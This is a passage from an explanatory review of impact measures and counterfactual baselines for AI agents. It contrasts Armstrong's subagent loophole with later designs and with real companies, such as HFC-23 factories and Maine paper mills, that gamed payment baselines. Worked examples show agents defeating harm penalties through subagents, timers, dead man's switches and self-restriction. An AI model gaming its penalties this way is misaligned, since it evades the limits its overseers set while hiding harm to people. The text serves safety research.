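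When the penalty counts only losses, the agent has to keep control of its subagent instead. In one version, the agent has the only pair of legs and would have to give them to the subagent. It could then no longer reach the red button itself, so it would incur a penalty unless the subagent obeyed its orders. The agent can therefore build an obedient subagent without penalty, but it cannot use an independent one to avoid the penalty.

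Attainable utility counts both gains and losses, so the agent must keep its own measured ability constant. Armstrong compares this to a rule about how much cash a person carries. The person can obey the rule by spending cash as it comes in while keeping a bank card that lets them withdraw more at any time.

Armstrong objects to adding the subagent's abilities to the penalty because designers would first have to define a subagent. He imagines the agent setting a boulder rolling towards the blue button. The boulder has no policy, so it makes little sense to ask what would happen if it decided to turn south. A subagent with a fixed program may have no more choice about its route than the boulder does.

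His results for the three measures are:

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without penalty? | Does the subagent defeat the penalty under initial inaction? | And under a stepwise baseline without rollouts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Mostly | Yes |

An earlier version of this table gave one answer per measure. Krakovna asked Armstrong to separate the effects of the baseline and the deviation measure. She suspected that twenty billion questions would also fail under a stepwise baseline, and he confirmed this. She also expected attainable utility to work as well as relative reachability under an initial inaction baseline. His analysis supports this for losses but not for gains, and a major reason for using attainable utility was to limit gains in power.

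The good result for relative reachability is also limited. Naiff and Goel accept Armstrong's argument but point out that relative reachability does not stop an agent from gaining power. A powerful enough agent can do a lot of damage while keeping every state reachable. They add that an agent might get around a limit on its abilities by persuading a person to act for it, without building anything.

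### Turner's objections

One commenter argued that the loophole exists because attainable utility does not distinguish subagents from people. If a child breaks a vase, whether his parents are responsible depends partly on his age, and the commenter thought a robust measure would need similarly detailed rules about accountability. Turner disagreed, replying that simple measures had already worked in complex environments and that responsibility was a distraction.

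He did accept that an agent could make its measured power differ from its real power, and called this the main open problem for impact measures. His proposed repair was to drop the separate auxiliary rewards and use the agent's own task reward. The penalty is then proportional to

max{0, V(after acting) − V(after doing nothing)}

where V is the most the agent could still earn from its task. Turner reasoned that an agent gains power in order to do better at its own task. The reward after the penalty can never be greater than the reward before it, so an agent cannot become much better at earning the penalised reward unless V is also high.

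Armstrong replied that a subagent could defeat this version too. The agent could arrange the building work so that continuing and pausing for a turn led to the same V. Once the subagent was finished, the agent could stay inactive, and the penalty would again be zero. Turner broadly agreed that the measure fails if an agent can restrict its own future actions however it likes, and he wondered whether another design would remove the incentive. None of his other improvements had solved the problem, which he took as weak evidence that it was harder than the rest.

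Turner has since added a warning to the proposal. He now thinks it is a mistake to treat a reward function as the trained system's goal, because rewards shape a system's behaviour without necessarily becoming what it pursues. Armstrong's argument shows what would benefit an agent that does plan to maximise its penalised reward. He worked through his examples on paper without training any agents, so they are not evidence that a trained system would build a subagent to gain that benefit.

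### Later designs

Later work has narrowed the problem but has not solved it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, discusses penalizing an agent for losing flexibility, such as the ability to make electric cars. He expects that, when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, such penalties will lead an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. This fits Armstrong's result for losses. But a subagent that its maker can redirect is only as safe as its maker, and a penalty on losses does not limit how powerful the agent and its subagent become.

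Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, removes the feature that Armstrong identified as the cause. The design has five separate goals: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Their weights ensure that the task never outweighs the other four. The low-impact goal is a version of attainable utility with k auxiliary functions uᵢ:

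(1/k) Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

Here b is what the agent currently believes about the state of the world S, and b′ is what it expects to believe after acting. Each uᵢ scores the state itself, for example by whether the off switch works. The formula does not measure how high a score the agent could get if it tried, so the agent has no general reason to restrict its own options. This makes the measure more like twenty billion questions, and it has the same difficulty of choosing what to measure.

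Nayebi deals with subagents by making their creation an explicit action and requiring each one to inherit all five goals. Under these and other assumptions, he proves an upper limit on the probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. The inheritance rule applies only to systems that the agent creates through that action, so it would not cover Armstrong's boulder or a person the agent persuaded to do the work.

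*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the agent's own best totals with scores from outside overseers. But an agent that takes the baseline action still gets no penalty, whatever effects its earlier actions go on to have.

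## Companies paid against a counterfactual baseline

The experiments on baseline gaming used small gridworlds, but companies have faced a similar incentive. Some programmes pay a company for polluting less, or using less electricity, than a baseline, which is an estimate of what it would have done without the payment. The company can earn the money by making a real cut or by inflating the baseline.

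### Credits for destroying a waste gas

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a waste gas that warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying this gas, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide, and sell them to industrialised countries. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying the gas cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008.

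The baseline was a factory that released its HFC-23 into the air. Leaving out some small deductions, a factory's credits for a year were

11,700 × min(Q, Q₀) × min(w, w₀)

where Q is the factory's output of HCFC-22 in tonnes and w is its waste ratio, the tonnes of HFC-23 it produces per tonne of HCFC-22. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* describes the two caps. Q₀ is the factory's highest annual output between 2000 and 2004, and w₀ is its lowest annual waste ratio in those years or 3%, whichever is lower. UN officials added the caps because they expected that factories might otherwise produce extra gas in order to destroy it.

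Below the caps, each extra tonne of waste gas still raised the baseline by a tonne. With w₀ at 3%, a factory that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year earns 3.51 million credits if its waste ratio is 3%. If its engineers adjust the process to bring the ratio down to 1.1%, it earns 1.29 million. At €10 a credit, the cleaner process would cost the factory about €22 million a year in lost revenue.

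### What the factories did

The campaign group CDM Watch, now Carbon Market Watch, asked the UN to change the rules. Its request, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), drew on 163 monitoring reports from 17 projects. Eleven factories kept their waste ratio at or just above w₀, although the ratios of most factories had varied much more before the credits existed.

The best evidence came from two factories that reached their production cap early and then could not earn credits for a whole monitoring period. Both ran at a much lower waste ratio during that period, one as low as 1.1%. Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap, then cut or stopped production and started again on the first day of the next crediting year. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) reported the same pattern and concluded that the crediting rules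 appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 the factories made.

A UN technical panel then checked the allegations. It found that they were correct for the factories in question but not for every factory, since some did the opposite. It also found that 14 of the 19 registered factories had their highest output in the last year of the baseline period. Some may have been trying to raise Q₀, but demand for HCFC-22 was growing at the time, and some factories had switched to it from another product. The panel concluded that the rules could overstate the baseline, but that its data were not accurate enough to show which factories this applied to.

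The total effect on emissions is also uncertain. The 19 projects received over 540 million credits, about a third of all the CDM issued. The study that Carbon Pulse reported found that some projects earned far too many credits and others too few (a factory earns too few when it destroys gas above its caps). It also found that the two errors may have cancelled out. If so, the scheme was less damaging to the climate, but this doesn't contradict the evidence that individual factories responded to the baseline.

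Something similar happened in Russia under Joint Implementation, a separate UN scheme. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* describes three large projects that removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then produced more waste gas than ever before. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* attributes the finding to Schneider and Anja Kollmuss. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that at least two of the plants did not increase output of their main product to match, so growing demand is a poor explanation. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says that researchers can't prove fraud and can only point to the timing.

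### A regulator that knows the baseline and pays anyway

Better measurement might not have solved the problem. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Calel, 2011) describes a game in which the regulator knows the true baseline and still issues credits to a project that raises emissions. A developer first decides whether to build a factory. If it builds one, the regulator decides whether to issue credits for destroying the waste gas.

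The numbers below are invented to fit Calel's assumptions and leave out the small share of the climate damage that the developer bears. Credits sell for 5 each, and destroying 90 of the factory's 100 units of emissions costs 50.

| Outcome | Developer's profit | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer invests elsewhere | 200 | 5 |
| The factory runs without credits | 100 | 100 |
| The factory destroys its gas and sells 90 credits | 500 | 10 |

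The regulator would prefer the developer to invest elsewhere, and it can announce that it won't issue credits. But once the factory is running, emissions will be 100 if the regulator refuses credits and 10 if it issues them. The developer expects the regulator to give in, so it builds the factory, and it never has to threaten to release the gas. As with the flood in the cellar, an earlier step has made the alternative so bad that the regulator is better off accepting the damage.

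The result assumes that destroying the gas is cheap, that the factory is the developer's most profitable option only if it can sell credits, and that the regulator cannot bind itself in advance. Calel argues that repeating the game would not help, because a developer that always builds will always get its credits. But a developer that was refused credits after building would earn 100 instead of 200, so a regulator that refused a few times might deter other developers.

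The model also leaves out what happens to the credits. Whoever buys the 90 credits may emit 90 more units, bringing total emissions back to 100. A regulator that counted those emissions would gain nothing by giving in. The argument therefore applies better to direct payments than to tradable credits, and the size of those payments matters. Calel suggests a fund as a fallback. If the fund covered only the cost of 50, the factory would still make a profit of 100, and the developer would invest elsewhere.

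### Five days at a paper mill

Grid operators pay large customers to use less electricity when demand is high, an arrangement called *demand response*. A meter shows how much electricity a customer took from the grid, but the operator has to estimate how much the customer would have taken otherwise.

In 2007, New England's grid operator, ISO-NE, set a new customer's baseline using the customer's average consumption from the grid over its first five business days in the programme. After that, the baseline was a rolling average that excluded any day on which ISO-NE had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. The exclusion was meant to prevent a customer that really cut its consumption from lowering its own baseline and being paid less each time.

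Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine, normally met nearly all its electricity needs with its own generator. According to the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the mill followed a consultant's advice and turned the generator down on the five baseline days from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., the hours that counted toward the baseline. It then returned the generator to normal and offered every weekday to cut its consumption, nearly always at the minimum price of $50 per megawatt-hour. Market prices were almost always higher, so the grid operator, ISO-NE, accepted nearly every offer, and the inflated baseline hardly changed for six months. In that time the mill never reduced its consumption in response to an accepted offer.

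Another Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, did the same on a smaller scale, according to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013).

| | Rumford | Lincoln |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of extra electricity on the baseline days | $120,000 | $10,000 |
| Total paid by ISO-NE | $3,336,965 | $445,901 |
| Mill's share | $2,836,419 | $379,016 |
| Civil penalty | $10 million | $5 million |

Rumford admitted these facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. Lincoln argued that no rule had defined "normal" consumption. It also said that its generator was already reducing its demand on the grid, so turning the generator down showed what the mill would have used without that reduction. The two sides disagreed about the default policy, since Lincoln wanted to be compared with a mill that ran its generator less, and FERC with the mill as it usually ran. FERC pointed out that turning the generator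 down only in those hours had cost Lincoln money and served no legitimate purpose, and that conduct can be fraudulent without breaking any specific rule.

The penalties were smaller in practice. Rumford was bankrupt by the time it settled, and it paid $3.04 million in all, only $200,000 more than it had received. Lincoln went bankrupt in 2015, and FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016) states that the commission did not know how much the company would pay. Troutman Energy Report (2013) notes that FERC also assessed penalties of $7.5 million against the consulting firm behind Rumford's plan and $1.25 million against its managing partner.

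### Fixed and rolling baselines

ISO-NE's baseline was supposed to roll forward, but it left out days when ISO-NE accepted a company's offer, so the mills could in effect keep it at the inflated level. In February 2008, ISO-NE tied the minimum offer price to fuel prices, which raised it from $50 to $121. ISO-NE would then accept fewer offers, so baselines would update more often. ISO-NE told FERC that changing the baseline formula itself could take from several months to more than a year.

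A fully rolling baseline might have cut the false payments from $445,901 to about $50,000. If accepted days had counted in the average, with each new day weighted at 10%, the inflated part of the baseline would have shrunk by a tenth every day. At constant prices, the false payments would then have added up to ten times the $5,015 that ISO-NE paid for Lincoln's first day. Lincoln's share would have been about $43,000, still more than four times what it spent on inflating the baseline.

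The faster update would also reduce payments to honest customers. If a mill really cut its consumption by the same amount every day, its payments would shrink at the same rate, because the formula treats a real cut the same way as a return to normal.

Some grid operators use a baseline only hours old. PJM, which runs the grid in part of the eastern United States, let companies compare a customer's electricity use during an emergency with its use in the two hours before. Enerwise, a company that managed such customers, registered the authority that owns Baltimore's stadiums. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), the authority's staff testified that Enerwise told them to "turn on everything" they could before each event. In September 2010, just after PJM announced an emergency that would start in two hours, witnesses saw the lights come on at the Camden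 Yards baseball stadium, although there was no home game that day.

PJM noticed the irregular consumption, and neither Enerwise nor the authority received any payment based on it for 2010–11. Enerwise agreed to a $780,000 penalty without admitting or denying a violation. The penalty also covered a commitment that relied on two backup generators that could not reliably run together.

The mills had to inflate their baseline only once and could then collect for months, while the stadium had to do it before every event, each time paying for extra electricity and risking being noticed. But the stadium's gaming did more direct harm, because it raised consumption just as the grid was heading into an emergency.

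Operators can also ask customers to demonstrate the reduction. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025) describes stricter tests at MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States, in which some customers must deliver the full reduction they registered. But a test shows only what a customer can do on the day. When PJM required a test in 2009, Enerwise sent an engineer to keep both of the stadium's generators running for that one event.

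### What gave the companies away

Investigators couldn't observe what the companies would have done without the payments, so they looked for behaviour that followed the payment rules and had no other good explanation. Rumford's consumption jumped just before 7 a.m. and dropped just after 6 p.m., although the mill ran around the clock. The HFC-23 factories made less waste gas when the gas earned them nothing. FERC could also question people and read their messages, which showed that Lincoln had checked twice that accepted offers would freeze its baseline.

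Acting on the evidence took much longer. The mills' scheme ran for over six months before FERC opened an investigation in early 2008, and the penalties came five years later. Schneider co-wrote an early comment to the UN warning that credit revenue would greatly affect the cost of making HCFC-22. A Swiss group formally asked for a change in December 2007, and Carbon Market Watch complained in *Trouble with HFC-23 Projects (Newsletter #1)* (2009) that the CDM's board had still not considered the request. The board suspended the crediting method in 2010, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011).

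In April 2026, FERC ordered American Efficient and related companies to pay a $722 million penalty and return about $410 million. Unlike companies that inflate a record of their own consumption, they were paid for savings from an energy-efficiency project that FERC found did not reduce energy use. Enforcement cases can't show how common the behaviour is, because they include only companies that were caught.

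### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The paper mills falsified the evidence about what would have happened without the programme, but they didn't change what would have happened. Rumford would have run its generator as usual, and anyone with an accurate model of the mill could have worked that out. The cellar agent changes what its inaction would lead to, so a baseline predicted by an accurate model would include the flood, and the damage would not be counted. Calel's factory is more like the cellar agent, because once the factory exists, refusing to pay really would lead to the release of the gas.

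Companies are also run by people, who may hesitate to game a baseline. Rumford's senior managers repeatedly asked their consultant whether the plan was legitimate. At three HFC-23 projects, the waste ratio sometimes fell below w₀ even though this cost money, and Carbon Market Watch suggested that the operators either had not noticed the incentive or did not want to exploit it. An agent that only maximises its penalised reward has no such scruples, and a fine deters it only if being caught lowers that reward.

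Auditors of AI agents have one advantage over the HFC-23 investigators, who had to wait for two factories to reach their caps before they could see how those factories ran without credits. A developer can run the same agent many times from the same starting point, with and without the harm penalty, and compare what it does. The comparison is informative as long as the agent behaves in these tests as it would in real use.

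## Which baseline designs resist gaming

Researchers have proposed several fixes for these flaws. Five cases are useful for testing them: the rescued vase, the car at the red light, the cellar with the flood device, the robot that blocks its own path, and the diner's sushi. A design passes a case if it counts the damage and gives the agent no reason to cause it.

### Changing the reward

The simplest repair is to keep the initial inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step on which the task stays done. Krakovna and colleagues argue for this kind of reward but did not test it. In the vase example, a reward of 4 points per step outweighs the 3-point penalty. With 16 steps left after the rescue, keeping the vase safe earns 16 points, and putting it back after two steps earns 2. If the reward is smaller than the penalty, the agent does best by never rescuing the vase, so designers need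 a good estimate of the penalty before they set the reward.

The initial inaction baseline already resists gaming in the red light and cellar examples. Whether it also resists gaming by self-restriction depends on the deviation measure. The robot can still gain by restricting itself if the measure is attainable utility, but not if it is based on what happens to the vase, the pedestrian or the goods.

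The hybrid version described earlier restarts the baseline whenever the agent earns a reward, so a one-time reward for the rescue is enough. But the agent has some control over when it earns rewards, so it also has some control over the baseline.

Suppose the cellar agent earns a small reward for each crate it shelves. It arms the timer at step 1 and shelves a crate at step 5. Shelving the crate restarts the baseline, so the timer is already running in the new baseline. The rollouts at the restart last nine steps and end at step 14, before the flood at step 20. When the agent takes the shortcut at step 15, the baseline rollout includes the flood, so the measured harm is 0.

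Full-length rollouts at each restart would detect the timer, but they can bring back the problem at the red light. If the car earns a reward between A and the light, the agent is penalized for the predicted collision at that moment, and braking afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. The more often the agent earns rewards, the more this design resembles the stepwise baseline.

### A safe default policy

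Designers can also keep the stepwise baseline and replace the no-op with a default policy that behaves safely. With a default that can drive, both the collision at the red light and the coffee spilled on the winding road count as harm. Setting off from A incurs no penalty, because the default would stop in time. In the cellar, a default that resets any timer it finds would save all the goods, so the shortcut incurs a penalty of 30.

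The agent can defeat this design by building something that the default policy cannot handle. Suppose resetting the timer takes a code that only the agent knows. With nine-step rollouts, arming the timer at step 1 still incurs no penalty. By step 15, the default outcome is again a flooded cellar, because each comparison starts from the latest state, in which the agent has already armed the timer.

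### Comparing whole futures from every state

*Do No Harm* (Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker, 2024) compares the agent with a safe default policy from every state the agent visits. Designers training a driving agent often set a limit, such as staying inside a corridor, and raise the penalty for breaking it until the agent complies. But the agent may start in a state where a crash is already unavoidable, such as moving fast towards a wall on a slippery floor. No penalty can prevent that crash, so the penalty keeps rising and destabilises the training. To avoid this, the paper penalises only the violations that the agent causes or makes worse.

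Let g measure how badly a state breaks the limit, with zero or less meaning that the state is safe. For each visited state sₜ, the method works as follows:

1. Take the agent's actual future from sₜ and find the worst violation in it, G(sₜ). Later violations count for slightly less.
2. Simulate what would have happened if the default policy had taken over at sₜ, with the same road friction and other chance events. Find the worst violation in that future, Gμ(sₜ), where μ is the default policy.
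3. Calculate the harm at that state: h(sₜ) = max{0, G(sₜ) − max{0, Gμ(sₜ)}}.

Because of the inner maximum, the agent must stay within the limit but can get closer to it than the default would. Training then aims to reduce the expected value of the largest discounted h over the whole run to zero.

The formula that Richens and colleagues propose covers a single decision. Vaskov and colleagues extended it to the whole future because an agent may take several steps to reach a point where a crash is unavoidable. Speeding towards a wall is a simple way for an agent to commit itself to a crash. Once the brakes can no longer stop the car in time, the default policy would crash too, so a comparison from that moment shows no harm. A comparison from a few steps earlier, when braking would have worked, still counts the crash as harm.

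### The same idea with utilities

Vaskov and colleagues apply their method to driving limits, but it carries over to a person's utility. Let U be how well things actually turn out for the person, and Uμ(sₜ) how well they would have turned out if the default policy had taken over at sₜ. The harm is the largest shortfall from any visited state:

harm = maxₜ max{0, Uμ(sₜ) − U}

This gives the right answers for the vase, the red light and the cellar, even if the default policy is to do nothing. The table gives a surviving pedestrian a utility of 10:

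| Course of action | Best default outcome from any visited state | Actual outcome | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue the vase and keep it safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and put it back | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake at the red light | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Run the red light | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Arm the timer, take the shortcut, reset the timer | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Arm the timer and let the cellar flood | 100 | 0 | 100 |

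For the vase, the best default outcome comes from the state just after the rescue, when doing nothing would have left the vase whole. An agent that never touches the vase never reaches that state, so its measured harm is 0. For the car and the cellar, the best default outcome comes from the starting state. The dead man's switch and the timer with a secret code give the same result as the ordinary timer, because the agent had built none of these devices at the start.

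The agent's later actions can't change what the default policy would have achieved from a state the agent has already visited. Visiting new states can raise the maximum of these values but can't lower it. To keep its measured harm low, the agent has to make the person's actual outcome good or avoid creating better prospects that it will later destroy.

The robot gains nothing by blocking itself, since the formula does not depend on what the agent can do. Taking the sushi off the belt deprives the diner of a meal, so it counts as harm. An agent that follows the default policy throughout has a measured harm of 0, so the measure alone gives it no reason to interfere with anyone.

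The agent can still offset a harm to a person by paying that same person. If the designers restart the measure with each new task, the agent can also arm a device at the end of one task and exploit it in the next.

### The rover and the trailer

Vaskov and colleagues tested their method in two driving simulations. In the first, a rover had to get round a U-shaped track without knowing exactly how slippery the floor was. Its default policy was to brake as hard as possible and steer towards the middle of the corridor. In the second, a truck had to park a trailer, and its default was to brake hard and hold the wheel still. They tested each trained agent from 20,000 random starting points. The default policy itself would have broken the limit when started from half of those points in the rover task and 22% of them in the trailer task.

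In the table, success means the agent reached the goal safely from a start where the default would have stayed safe. Harm means it caused or worsened a violation.

| Training method | Rover: success | Rover: harm | Trailer: success | Trailer: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise the size of the harm | 96% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Penalise the probability of harm | 99% | 2% | 93% | 17% |
| Cap the probability of a violation at the default policy's average | 97% | 4% | 92% | 19% |
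| Cap the average violation at the default policy's average | 96% | 6% | 79% | 23% |
| Direct Behavior Specification, an existing method | 95% | 6% | 90% | 18% |

Each of the two harm penalties did best in one task. Vaskov and colleagues suggest that the trailer agent could avoid all harm in some states only by braking at exactly full force, which their training method rarely tried. The comparison with the existing method is not quite fair, because its agents trained only from easier starts. The agents in the third row are a better comparison, because they trained from the same starts as the harm-penalised agents. Compared with them, the harm penalties' advantage is small for the rover and larger for the trailer, where penalising the size of the harm cut its frequency from 19% to 11%.

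The extra simulations increased training time modestly, by 5% for the rover and 25% for the trailer. The results also show that the method can account for a speeding vehicle's inability to stop immediately. Neither task gave the agent a way to sabotage the default policy on purpose, so the results provide little evidence about deliberate baseline gaming.

### What this method costs

The method needs a default policy that people can trust. Braking is a good default for a rover, but it's hard to name an equally safe action for an agent that runs a payroll or answers patients' questions. A default that does badly from every state the agent visits hides harm, as doing nothing does on the winding road.

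This design also needs a world model that can predict the default policy's whole future from each state the agent visits. The rover's designers had the simulator itself, so they knew the friction and the other chance events exactly. They simulated only five steps at a time and used a learned estimate for the rest. In a real setting, taking the maximum of such estimates would exaggerate their errors. If an agent visits 100 states and each estimate has an independent error of about one unit, the largest estimate will be about 2.5 units too high, and a harmless agent would appear to have done that much harm.

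Harm caused by other people's reactions also counts against the agent. Suppose an agent truthfully tells a landlord that a tenant is behind on the rent, and the landlord evicts the tenant. If the agent had said nothing, the tenant would still have a home, so the eviction counts as the agent's harm. The path-specific version of counterfactual harm can leave out effects that pass through other people's decisions, but then an agent could persuade someone else to do damage without it counting as the agent's harm.

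Finally, the method penalises the agent for ending help it has given. Suppose an agent lends a neighbour a bicycle for a week. Under the default of doing nothing, the neighbour would keep the bicycle. Collecting it on the agreed day therefore leaves the neighbour worse off than the default would, just as putting the vase back on the belt leaves its owner worse off. An agent under a heavy harm penalty might therefore refuse to lend anything. The designers could write a default policy that collects loans on time, but they would have to do the same for every other kind of temporary help.

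### One-step comparisons

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* also covers a series of decisions but uses a stepwise baseline. At each step, the method estimates the probability that the chosen action gives a worse immediate outcome than a reference action would in the same state. It then subtracts β times that probability from the outcome. The reference can be one fixed action or whatever a baseline policy would do in the current state. Either way, the comparison starts from the state the agent's earlier actions produced.

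The paper does not discuss whether an agent could exploit this, but the cellar example shows how one could. If the reference action is doing nothing, arming the dead man's switch counts as harmless because it has no immediate effect on the goods. At step 15, doing nothing would flood the cellar at once, so the shortcut looks better than the reference action. The ordinary timer would not have this effect, because at step 15 the flood is still five steps away, while the shortcut's loss of 30 is immediate.

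For the same reason, the method misses delayed harm. When an agent puts the vase back on the belt, nothing breaks at that moment, and by the time the vase falls, the reference action would lead to the same result.

The method was tested on 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly records. With β at 7 and under one assumption about how the outcomes of different treatments are related, the estimated harm rate fell from 26.8% to 6.5%, while the average outcome fell by 16%. However, the evaluation used the same one-step comparison as the training, so it could not show whether the policy had also made the reference treatment look worse.

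### Keeping future tasks possible

The future-task reward that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020 pays the agent for preserving options. At each step, the method imagines giving the agent a new task: reaching some goal state i. It gives the same task to an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the state that the default policy would have produced by now. Whichever agent arrives first waits for the other. In a deterministic world, and leaving out a factor for timing, the extra reward is

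β · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′)

where F(i) is the probability of task i, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent needs and Nᵢ′ is the number the reference agent needs.

This reward provably creates no incentive to interfere. An agent that follows the default policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so Nᵢ = Nᵢ′. Since max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′) can never be less than Nᵢ′, no other policy can earn more. The agent also gains nothing by restricting itself, because blocking its own path can only increase the number of steps it needs.

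The proof does not cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a visitor enters a room and knocks over a vase on 10% of visits. The agent should not interfere when the visitor would knock it over, but it should keep the vase safe on all other visits. The baseline must therefore match the particular visit, not the average one. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues did not know how to do this outside a simulator. Vaskov and colleagues face the same difficulty when they infer the chance events behind a real run.

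In the gridworld experiments, the agent had to collect coins with boxes in the way. An agent rewarded only for being able to return to the starting state trapped every box where it could not be moved back, just like an agent with no extra reward. Collecting a coin was already irreversible, so trapping boxes did not reduce its reward any further. An agent with the exact future-task reward trapped neither box in a two-box puzzle, but the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A version that used a neural network trapped 0.53 boxes per episode in the two-box puzzle and 1.04 in the three-box puzzle.

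In these experiments, the method estimated the default outcome from what happened when the agent took no-ops. Wherever the agent had not yet tried a no-op, the method assumed that nothing would change. This worked about as well as an exact model in small gridworlds, but an agent that can plan might distort the estimate by choosing where to take no-ops.

The future-task reward starts its baseline at the beginning of the episode, so it handles the red light and cellar examples. That baseline also brings the problem with the rescued vase, which Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to fix.

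### A fixed level of utility

Beckers and colleagues compare outcomes with a default utility, a threshold such as an intact vase or goods worth 100, instead of with an alternative course of events. The agent's actions do not directly change this threshold, and the definition counts the damage in the red-light and cellar cases as harm.

Beckers and colleagues object that a default action can excuse too much. If the default is no treatment, a clinic that treats nobody causes no harm. In the example with two treatments, they set the threshold at recovery and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. In a later paper, they find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Under the same method and independence assumption, leaving everyone untreated would harm 46%.

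The agent may still be able to influence the threshold through the people who set it. Suppose medication keeps a patient at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores 90% of patients to 1 and kills the other 10%. With a threshold of 1, medication has a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of 0.1. Beckers and colleagues suggest that 0.5 is a reasonable threshold for a patient who has got used to the medication. Medication then has a harm of 0 and surgery an expected harm of 0.05. An agent that earns more from prescribing medication could delay the operation until the lower threshold seems normal.

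An agent can also remove its better options. In another example, a diner called Alice should tip $20 but has only $5 in her wallet. She does no harm by tipping $5, because she cannot give more. The tip would still count as harmless if she had left the rest of her money at home on purpose. The definition would count the harm only if the causal model included her decision to leave the money behind.

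Richens and colleagues raise a different problem. Someone who steals half of a lottery prize has surely harmed the winner, even if the winner is still rich. A threshold set before the win would miss this harm, and one set afterwards has to be updated as events happen. The definition can also encourage an agent to interfere, because it treats failing to act as a possible cause of harm. If a man is about to lose money on a bad bet and the agent could block the payment, letting him go ahead may count as harming him.

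### The world without the agent

Marklund and colleagues use the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. They also define an *orthogonal value*, the value of a simple course of events that has nothing to do with what people want. An agent's performance V is η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · V(orthogonal) + (1 − η) · V(no agent)

At η = 0 the threshold is the no-agent value, and at η = 1 it is the orthogonal value.

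In the gridworld example, the no-agent value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the world's good starting state, and 3.7 from improvements people would later make. An agent that froze the world in its starting state would therefore score 4.1, almost halfway from the no-agent value to the orthogonal value. The same agent would get a perfect score under a starting-state baseline.

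The agent cannot change the no-agent value. But Marklund and colleagues offer it as a way to judge performance, and turning it into a penalty would require knowing people's true preferences. Comparing the agent with this baseline also adds gains and losses together, so an agent that ruins the goods in the cellar can stay above the baseline by doing enough good elsewhere. An agent that rescues the vase and then breaks it ends up level with the baseline.

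### The designs compared

The entries marked "tested" come from experiments in small gridworlds, and the rest come from working through the examples. In the tests of the stepwise design, doing nothing was already a safe default.

| Design | Vase | Red light | Cellar | Self-restriction | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial inaction, with reward while the task stays done | Pass if the reward exceeds the penalty | Pass | Pass | Depends on the deviation measure | Pass (tested) |
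| Initial inaction, restarted at each reward | Pass | Pass if no reward comes before the light | Fail with short rollouts | Depends on the deviation measure | Pass |
| Stepwise, with a safe default policy | Pass (tested) | Pass | Pass if the default can disarm the device | Depends on the deviation measure | Pass (tested) |
| Largest shortfall from any visited state | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
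| One-step harm rate, compared with doing nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail with the dead man's switch | Pass | Fail if the loss comes later |
| Future-task reward | Fail with a one-time reward | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (tested) |
| Default utility | Pass if the threshold is a whole vase | Pass | Pass | Fail if the model omits the earlier step | Fail for some choices people make themselves |
| No-agent value | Fail | Pass unless gains outweigh the loss | Pass unless gains outweigh the loss | Pass | Pass unless gains outweigh the loss |

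The design in the fourth row has the best results, but no experiment has tested it on these cases, and it has all the drawbacks of Vaskov and colleagues' method.

### Steerable or out of date

These baseline designs seem to face a dilemma. An agent can steer a baseline that depends on its past actions, but a baseline that doesn't depend on them becomes less like the present over time. For example, a payroll company's baseline might still include clerks three years after they left.

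With the largest-shortfall measure, the agent's past actions affect the baseline but can only raise it, so the first half of the dilemma is not strictly true.

The second half is harder to avoid because that measure keeps comparing outcomes with the starting state. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 people have an accident each year, and the agent's presence causes many small delays that change which people have one. If the two groups of victims are unrelated, about 990 of the actual victims would have been safe in the baseline. A measure that counts each person's losses and ignores gains would attribute 990 accidents to the agent, even though the total has not changed.

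Designers could limit each comparison to the next 100 steps, but the agent could wait out the limit. It could arm the dead man's switch at step 1, do harmless work, and take the shortcut at step 102. By then, the comparison from the starting state would have ended, and in every later comparison, a default of doing nothing would flood the cellar. A longer limit would make the agent wait longer but allow more drift.

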